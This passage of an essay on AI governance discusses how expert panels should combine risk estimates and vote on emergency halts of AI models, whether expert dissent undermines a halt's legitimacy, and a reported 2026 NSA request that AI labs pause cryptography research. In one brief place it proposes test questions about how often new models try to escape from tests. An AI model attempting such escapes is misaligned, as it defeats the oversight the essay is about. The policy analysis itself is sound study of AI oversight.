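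The ordinary average and the geometric mean can also give one member too much influence. If the scientist at 30% said 90% to get her way, the ordinary average would rise to 31%. If the scientist at 1% said one in a million, the geometric mean would fall to 0.2%. The median would stay at 3% in both cases, so it is the safest choice when members may exaggerate.

Averaging can also understate a danger when experts have separate evidence. Suppose two experts start at 5%, and each finds a different sign of danger that raises her own estimate to 17%. Their average is 17%, but anyone who knew about both signs should put the danger at about 46%, because each sign multiplies the odds by four. If they had both found the same sign, 17% would be right. Whatever formula is used, someone has to ask the experts what they saw to know which figure is right.

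### Weighting experts by their record

Some experts also make better estimates than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model, which tests experts first and gives more weight to those who do better. The test questions come from the experts' field, and the analysts know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. In a study of food poisoning, for example, analysts asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Each expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time.

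The method scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures whether the true answers fall inside the expert's ranges about as often as they should. If seven of ten answers fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, since sound ranges would produce a result that bad only about once in 110,000 tries. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't score well by claiming that almost anything is possible. The analysts ignore experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off and combine the remaining experts' forecasts, weighted by the product of their two scores.

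Tests of this kind are worth running because experts can be poor judges of uncertainty. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Governments and scientists have used the classical model to study nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

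Early evidence for the weights was weaker than it looked. They beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the researchers judged the results with the method's own formula, on the same questions they had used to set the weights. Later analyses set the weights with some of the questions and tested them on the rest. In an early analysis of this kind, the weights did better in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily have been luck. Colson and Cooke then found that they did better in 26 of 33 more recent studies, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, raised the count to 42 of 49.

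These later results are good evidence that weighting can help, though the method's inventor co-wrote both papers. The weighted forecasts were more informative but had slightly lower statistical accuracy, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Giving up accuracy for informativeness could be a mistake when deciding on an emergency halt, because a range that is too narrow might leave out the catastrophe.

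Weighting can also concentrate power. In 12 of the 33 studies, the best-scoring weighted combination was the same as the best expert's forecast alone. If a law based halts on such weights, one member of a ten-person panel could end up deciding alone, even though nobody had chosen that person to do so.

Weights also can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. When Kohli weighted the nine AI judges by their accuracy, the accuracy of their majority vote on the main test rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that Cooke's method gave groups of AI models the best overall balance of accuracy and reliability, with a clearer advantage when some members were unreliable. The two findings are compatible because a poor record can identify one bad judge in a good group but can't provide evidence that the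 whole group lacks.

### Testing experts on harms that have never happened

Cooke's method needs questions with known answers, but there are no past AI catastrophes on which to test experts. The best substitute is to test them on nearer-term events and hope that their skill carries over.

So far there is little sign that the rule for combining expert opinions changes the outcome. In 2022 a tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters on 172 questions about threats to humanity. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had answers. Participants' accuracy on these had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a long-term disaster was. Weighting participants by their short-term record would therefore have done little to settle whether the worried or the sceptical were right. The median forecast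 was, however, much more accurate than the typical individual's on the short-term questions.

The tournament's results agree with Todd's finding that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes on four measures of progress an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%. But this doesn't show that the experts are better judges of whether people would lose control of a model.

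*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. The results would help decide how much weight to give longer-range forecasts. A halt panel could use questions that can be answered even sooner, such as how often a new model will try to escape from a test or whether a second laboratory will reproduce an alarming result. These would test judgement about the early steps towards a disaster. The last steps, such as whether a power company could contain an attack, would need different questions and probably different experts.

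The answers to such questions would also tend to be correlated. If AI progressed faster than expected, an expert who had misjudged only the general pace could get most of the questions wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that the usual scoring counts these errors as independent. In simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of sound experts rejected up to 68% of them. Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 related questions in three real studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. An AI panel would need many varied questions before it could fairly give anyone less weight. Until then, it would probably do better to use the median and publish each member's record.

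A probability can also hide how much an expert doesn't know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking for three numbers that add up to one: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and how much remains unknown. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0. Another might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which has the same ratio of evidence for and against but leaves almost everything unknown. The threshold formula treats the two experts alike, although the second has a much better reason to support a short halt for testing.

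### Raising the bar as a halt gets longer

A short halt usually does less harm than a long one, so it should need fewer votes. Suppose again that a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a long false halt. A long halt should then need votes from three of the five experts. If a six-week pause does a tenth as much harm as the long halt, a missed danger is 500 times as bad as a needless pause. Two votes are then enough, provided testing would reveal the danger in time. A pause of a few days would need only one vote if it did less than a twenty-fourth as much harm as the long halt.

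A law could combine these steps. Two of the five experts could start a six-week pause, during which all five would run new tests and report again. A long halt would then require at least five of the ten findings from both rounds to indicate danger, so the threshold would rise from two-fifths of the findings to half. The table compares this rule with a single vote that requires three experts to support a halt. In measuring harm, it counts each needless pause as one-tenth of a long false halt.

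| Rule | Missed dangers per 1,000 models | Safe models paused | Safe models stopped for longer | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, three of five | 2.9 | 0 | 55 | 200 |
| Two steps, with independent new evidence | 0.6 | 250 | 28 | 81 |
| Two steps, with no new evidence | 2.9 | 250 | 55 | 225 |

With good new evidence, the two-step rule misses fewer dangers than the single vote and causes fewer long false halts. But if the experts merely repeat their first findings, it leads to the same long-term decisions as the single vote and adds 250 needless pauses. The benefit comes from the tests, so a panel that orders a pause should also state which tests it wants and who will run them.

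The FRONTIER Act requires a fuller finding for its final order than for its provisional one, but the same Secretary makes both decisions, so the final order doesn't require more people to agree.

The main objection is that short halts may turn into long ones. An official who lets a model restart will be blamed if it causes a disaster, while few people will notice the medicines or software lost if a safe model stays halted. Those who started the halt may also not want to admit that it was unnecessary. In 2011, Germany ordered its oldest reactors to close for three months, and none of them restarted.

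In the example, the two-step rule remains better than the single vote unless the panel, out of habit, extends more than about 56% of the pauses that its own rule says should end. A law can also counter this habit by letting a halt lapse unless enough members vote to continue it. People who took no part in the first vote could cast some of the later votes.

Temporary halts do sometimes end. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing the work. But those scientists had stopped their own research and presumably wanted to resume it, whereas an official who halts a company's model may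 gain nothing from its return.

If the voting threshold for an extension rises too far, the panel will release dangerous models. If an extension needed four votes out of five and no new evidence had arrived, the panel would release about a quarter of them. An automatic expiry would also reward a developer for delaying the tests. The law could pause the countdown to expiry whenever a developer refuses the access that testers need.

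## Whether expert dissent makes a halt illegitimate

Unless a law requires unanimity, a panel can order a halt that some of its members think is unjustified. If three of five experts vote to stop a model, the developer can fairly ask why it should obey when the other two think the model is safe. That is a question about legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected have good reason to accept the order even if they think it is mistaken.

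The developer's argument has four steps:

1. An order that forces people to stop what they are doing needs a justification that they have good reason to accept.
2. Only a finding that the system is dangerous can justify a halt.
3. If qualified experts reject that finding, the people who must obey have no good reason to accept it.
4. A halt over the objections of qualified experts is therefore illegitimate.

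### Where the argument fails

Many political philosophers would agree that coercion needs an acceptable justification. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked citizens to settle fundamental political questions with reasons that others could reasonably accept, and he allowed those reasons to include the conclusions of science only "when these are not controversial". An order to stop a training run probably doesn't raise a fundamental question in his sense, but a developer could reasonably argue that the same principle should apply to it.

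People can accept an order without accepting every finding behind it. Someone who loses a lawsuit may be sure that the judge misread the evidence and still have good reason to pay, because the judge heard both sides, explained the ruling and allowed an appeal. A developer could accept a halt for similar reasons if the decision-maker had listened to the developer's experts.

A halt can be justified without a finding that a model is dangerous, if the chance of danger is high enough. If the threshold for a halt is a 2% chance of danger, a scientist who is 97% sure that a model is safe would reject the statement "this model is dangerous", yet her 3% doubt is enough to support the order. She may also object because she would tolerate more risk than the official would, but on that point her view counts no more than any other citizen's. When two competent teams test the same model and get very different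 results, their disagreement can itself be a reason for a short halt, if more tests would show which team is right.

The third step is the weakest, because it lets any qualified expert who disagrees veto a halt. There will almost always be one, so practically every halt would be illegitimate, including those that nearly all scientists supported. The developer could argue instead that only substantial dissent makes a halt illegitimate, but then somebody has to judge how many experts disagree, what they have examined and how good their reasons are.

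Carrying on also imposes a contested judgement on other people. If a model might help someone design a virus, everyone who could catch the virus bears the risk, and nobody asked for their agreement. If expert disagreement about the model's safety made it wrong to halt, it would be equally wrong to carry on.

The developer can fairly reply that a government threatening people with prison needs more justification than a company continuing lawful work, and that the company's loss from a halt is certain while the public's loss from carrying on is only possible. The threshold formula can account for this. If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false halt, and the use of force makes a false halt twice as bad, the threshold rises from about 2% to about 4%. The reply is also a good argument for short halts and compensation. But it doesn't rule halts out, since police may stop a drunk driver who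 has not yet hit anyone.

Expert dissent doesn't make a halt illegitimate, but it does give the official who orders the halt a duty to answer the dissenters. If the official hides the dissent, or can't explain why it doesn't change the decision, the developer can't tell a justified order from an arbitrary one.

### What American courts require

American law comes close to this position. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), which concerned a dam on Elk Creek in Oregon. The Army Corps of Engineers had concluded in 1980 that the dam would have no major effect on fish production. Two biologists at the state's wildlife department later wrote an internal memorandum suggesting that the dam would harm fishing downstream. Four nonprofit groups sued, arguing that the Corps had to revise its environmental study. The Corps hired two independent experts,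 who found significant fault with the research behind the memorandum. It also explained in a formal report why no revision was necessary.

The justices unanimously sided with the Corps. They held that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on "the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts", even if a court would find the other side more persuasive. But judges must review the record carefully and satisfy themselves that the agency made a reasoned decision.

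A Secretary of Commerce who halted a model on the advice of government scientists, and explained in writing why the developer's scientists were wrong, would therefore have a strong case. The case would be weaker if the government's own scientists dissented. In the earlier example of a half-trained model, an outside auditor put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and CAISI put it at 1%. A Secretary who sided with the auditor would be rejecting the department's own experts and would need a better explanation than *Marsh* provides.

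The justices gave the memorandum less weight partly because the biologists who wrote it had not promptly told the Corps about their concern. Discounting dissent for that reason would be unfair to many employees of AI companies, who may stay silent because they have signed confidentiality agreements. A law on halts could protect staff who take a technical objection to the government, whether they think a model is dangerous or a halt is a mistake.

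*Marsh* also concerned disputed facts. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. A court reviewing a halt under the FRONTIER Act might therefore defer to the Secretary on what the tests showed but not on what "imminent" means.

Regulators can also act before anyone has proved harm. In the early 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The law let it regulate an additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm. Such proof was hard to get because people also absorbed lead from food and paint, and scientists could find no unexposed group for comparison. The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) upheld the rules five to four.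 The majority held that a regulator may draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, though not from "hunches or wild guesses". It noted that a hurricane can endanger a town that then escapes unharmed. A halt can likewise be justified even if scientists later find that the model was safe.

According to ELR's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, a summary in an environmental law journal, the judges treated danger as a product of a harm's likelihood and severity, within reasonable limits. That is close to the reasoning behind the threshold formula. They also accepted that studies can together support a decision even if none proves anything alone. This would help an official who had several worrying test results but no disaster to cite.

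The EPA took nearly three years to go from its first notice to its final rules. It published three reports on the health evidence, invited comments and held hearings in three cities. The rules then reduced lead in gasoline over five years. An official who stops a model overnight can't claim to have tested the objections as thoroughly, so the first order should last only a short time.

Another part of the lead law is worth copying. Before banning an additive outright, the EPA had to find that the likely replacement would not endanger health as much or more. An AI law could similarly require an official to consider, before halting a model, which model people would use instead. The security experts raised this point in their June letter when they warned about Chinese models.

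The Supreme Court later limited precaution in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), a case about benzene, which causes cancer. A plurality of the justices held that the workplace safety agency had to find a significant risk before it tightened its rules. They suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was plainly not significant but that a one-in-a-thousand chance might be. They also said the agency could make cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. On that reasoning, a respectable minority of scientists could be enough to support a halt, but one alarmed expert with an untested theory probably would not be. The justices were interpreting the workplace safety statute, so a law on AI could set a different standard.

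### Whether officials should follow the majority of experts

*Marsh* lets an agency choose between experts, perhaps too freely. Vermeule (2009) argues in *The Parliament of the Experts* that an expert panel's vote on questions of fact, causation or prediction will on average be more accurate than an agency head's own judgement. He would let agencies justify a decision by citing the number of experts who support it. He would also make them follow a clear majority unless they had a good reason to distrust the vote itself, such as evidence that the members were biased or had all relied on one faulty source.

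This would have usefully constrained officials in June 2026, when they acted against Anthropic without an expert vote either way. It would also make it harder for a Secretary to pick the one scientist who said what the President wanted to hear. Vermeule's exception matters for AI because experts who rely on the same tests can make the same mistake.

An official can order a halt without overruling a panel that voted the model safe, because the panel voted on the facts and the decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. In the earlier panel of five, a three-to-two vote that a model is safe still leaves a 1.3% chance that it is dangerous. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false halt, the official should halt when the chance of danger is above about 1%, and so should order the halt here. A court would be wrong to treat the panel's vote as a verdict on the halt.

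Even a unanimous expert panel wouldn't have the right to decide for everyone else. David Estlund puts the objection this way in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Under Vermeule's rule, the agency decides but must explain any departure from the experts, which seems a sensible compromise for questions of fact.

### Pamuk's case for arguing in public

The judges who upheld the lead rules disagreed about how courts should handle science. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought that judges without technical training were poor critics of technical evidence and should instead make agencies expose their reasoning to scientists and the public. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough to review the evidence themselves.

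In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that scientists make value judgements when they choose what to study, which methods to use and how much evidence is enough. By the time a committee gives officials an agreed statement, it has already made some choices that citizens might want to make differently. She therefore thinks the public should see where scientists disagree and be able to question them about it.

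Pamuk's main proposal is a new version of the "science court" that the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz suggested in 1967. Kantrowitz wanted scientists to act as judges and rule only on facts, leaving values to politicians. Pamuk doubts that anyone can separate facts from values so neatly. In her version, scientists with opposing views would question one another before a jury of ordinary citizens, who would give a verdict on a policy question that depends on the disputed science.

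A jury could have helped in the German case, where engineers could say how strong a reactor was but not how much risk Germans should accept. For an AI halt, citizens might hear one scientist defend an estimate of 10% and another defend 1%, learn how a halt would affect hospitals and companies, and then say which mistake they would rather risk. Their answer would carry some of the democratic authority that a technical panel lacks.

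The most obvious obstacle is time, because a jury could not meet before a same-day order, although it might meet during a 45-day provisional one. It could also consider invented cases in advance, as the monitoring board of the Women's Health Initiative did, so that officials would know roughly how much risk citizens would accept before an emergency arose. A persuasive speaker may also win over jurors despite having weaker evidence, so the court would need someone neutral to check factual claims.

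An adversarial hearing can also make a small disagreement look large. *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) found that people who read a comment from an expert on each side thought the experts were more divided, even when they saw how many experts held each view. If 95 of 100 scientists agree, giving each side one speaker misleads the jury. The organisers could reduce this by repeating the numbers or by allotting time according to how many qualified experts hold each view.

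### How visible dissent changes public support

Showing the public that experts disagree may reduce support for a halt. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, ran a survey experiment with about 1,000 Americans. They varied how strongly scientists agreed about an environmental problem and found that even a modest amount of dissent reduced support for a policy to deal with it.

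Later researchers have more often tested the opposite message, that scientists agree. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap, Veling and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation but changed their own factual beliefs by only about an eighth of one. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) studied 10,527 people. Telling them about the consensus made them slightly more worried about climate change but did not increase their support for public action.

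These results suggest that dissent may reduce support for a policy less than the 2014 experiment implies. The evidence is indirect, though, because learning that scientists disagree may lower support more than learning that they agree raises it.

Hiding doubt can also damage trust. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Playing down the uncertainty in scientific projections could raise support in the short term, but when the projections later changed, that gain could shrink and trust in science could even fall. An official who claims that all experts agree about a dangerous model runs a similar risk, since a single leaked memo could show that they don't.

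How officials describe doubt also affects public trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested 5,780 people and found that a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while vague wording reduced it more. They studied uncertain statistics rather than disagreement among experts, but the result is a reason to publish each expert's probability instead of saying that "some scientists disagree".

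None of these experiments involved an order that suddenly took away a product people were using. Users might be more receptive to dissent that gave them a reason to want the product back. Conversely, a dissenting scientist who publicly calls a model dangerous may reduce support for leaving it on.

Popularity is different from legitimacy. An official who conceals the objections may win more support for the order while giving people less reason to accept it.

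### Dissent that interested parties organise

A company that expects expert dissent to weaken a halt has a reason to produce some. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". The D.C. Circuit complained that the makers of lead additives had for years refused to accept growing evidence that their product added significantly to the lead in people's bodies. An AI developer facing a halt could pay for critical studies, recruit signatories for a letter or give its data only to sympathetic experts.

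Philosophers have tried to say when dissent like this does more harm than good. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, propose four conditions that together are enough:

- wrongly rejecting the warning would probably have severe consequences;
- the dissenting research breaks accepted scientific standards;
- the dissenters will not tolerate risks to producers but will tolerate risks to the public;
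- those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Almost any objection from an AI developer would meet the first and last conditions, because a catastrophe would be severe and would mostly hurt people outside the company. Most cases would therefore depend on the condition about scientific standards. That condition is useful in medicine, where researchers broadly agree on how to run a trial. AI testers have far fewer settled standards, so an official could too easily call an unfamiliar method a bad one.

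De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2018) argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* that no test reliably separates harmful dissent from useful dissent, and that using one would discourage honest critics. The Three Mile Island accident supports their caution, because a rule excluding dissenters with a stake in the outcome would have excluded the reactor designer's engineers, who were right about the hydrogen.

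It is safer to consider every objection and investigate the evidence behind it. The decision-maker could ask critics about their funding, what they personally examined, and which test result would change their minds. Someone with no stake in the outcome could then repeat the most important calculation or test. An expert who answers these questions openly deserves a careful reply, even if the developer pays her salary.

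The same questions apply to those who want a halt, such as the unnamed companies that called officials about Fable in June, because a company can gain customers when a competitor's model goes offline.

### Practices that answer dissent

An official can't make experts agree before issuing an emergency order, but four practices would give people who disagree with the order more reason to accept it.

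The order should state in writing the evidence of danger, the most important objection and why that objection did not change the decision. In *Marsh*, the Army Corps of Engineers could point to a report that did much of this. The first order might give only a page of reasons, with a fuller version a week later. The official should also let the developer reply, since skipping that step was one reason the shutdown of the Biblis reactors was unlawful.

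Experts who disagree should be able to publish a minority opinion next to the majority's, giving their probability estimate, their reasons and the test that would change their view. Readers could then see whether the two sides disagreed about the facts or about acceptable risk, and the opinions would help later panels learn whose judgement had been good. Some members might tone down their views to avoid public attacks, so a panel could publish the opinions at once and the names later.

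Dissenters can more easily accept a halt order they think is mistaken if it expires unless the official justifies it again. The expiry date also gives the majority a reason to run the tests the minority asked for.

Someone who did not issue the halt order should review it within days. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court let the government stop dangerous surface mines before any hearing, partly because the owners could get a quick hearing afterwards, with a decision on temporary relief within five days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might wait 45 days before a court could consider most objections. Judges could review a halt sooner without settling the science by asking whether the official had evidence, considered the main objection and chose a halt no broader than the danger required.

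A lawmaker who could require only one of these should probably choose written reasons, because reviewers and dissenters need something to examine. An expiry date is nearly as useful and very easy to write into an order.

### When the evidence is secret

These practices are hardest to follow when publishing the evidence would help an attacker. In December 2026, The New York Times was the first to report, citing anonymous sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked leading AI companies to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The agency also wanted any further work to go to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

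*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reported that Anthropic had been holding back code-breaking work since October, that Google's had nearly stopped in November, and that OpenAI had paused too. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that every company had complied. He reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

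As far as outsiders know, this was a request, not an order, and it covered one use of the models rather than their training or release. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a spy agency. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after NSA scrutiny, which he compared to "a secret regulatory regime". If so, officials may already have ordered halts that no outside expert had a chance to dispute.

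In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which use different mathematics. Outsiders can study those standards and will be able to see whether the companies switch their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, as promised. But the companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The statement didn't mention a pause.

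According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" on the same day that it and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if the weakness is serious but few attackers can exploit it yet. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the agencies meant this or disagreed with one another.

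Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use and posed no immediate threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the British had learned of it from their US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reported that the prime minister's office also agreed with the American assessment.

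A second government's opinion is useful, but the public doesn't know whether British mathematicians checked the work themselves or relied on what the Americans told them. Whitehouse's confirmation was also about the discovery, not the pause, and halting research on a weakness may do little good even if the weakness is real.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made that second point, apparently without having seen the secret findings. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that her company sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on trusting her.

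If foreign researchers would soon find the same weaknesses, a pause prevents little harm, and defenders lose time. The NSA's case is stronger if the American companies are far ahead. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. If that happened, continuing the research might lead to an earlier attack. The size of the American lead matters to both arguments, and outsiders can't measure it.

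The companies' view is also unclear. Both had reportedly paused, but their joint statement cited Goldwasser's argument against slowing research. OpenAI's Sam Altman, however, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work is done and "who sees what when". Executives may disagree with one another, or may not want to contradict the NSA in public.

Congress or the NSA could give a few independent cryptographers security clearances and ask them to check the findings without publishing them. Since 2015, the secret US court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint cleared outsiders to argue points that the government might leave out. Reviewers would have an easier task here than with most AI dangers, because they can check a mathematical proof step by step. They could report publicly whether the weakness was real and whether they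 agreed that a pause was needed, without saying which algorithm it affected. The NSA would have some influence over the result if it chose the reviewers, so a court or a congressional committee should choose them.

The agency could also publish a digital fingerprint of its written reasons now and release the document years later. Anyone could then check that officials had not rewritten their reasons, provided the fingerprinting algorithm had not been broken.

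The pause has no published end date. If Anthropic's pause began in October, it had lasted between 37 and 67 days when Reuters reported it on 7 December, and may already have exceeded the 45 days the FRONTIER Act would allow for a provisional order. According to The Jerusalem Post, the NSA was considering longer-lasting rules, including security clearances for researchers and a first look at significant findings. Publishing an expiry date for the pause or those rules would not reveal any of the mathematics.
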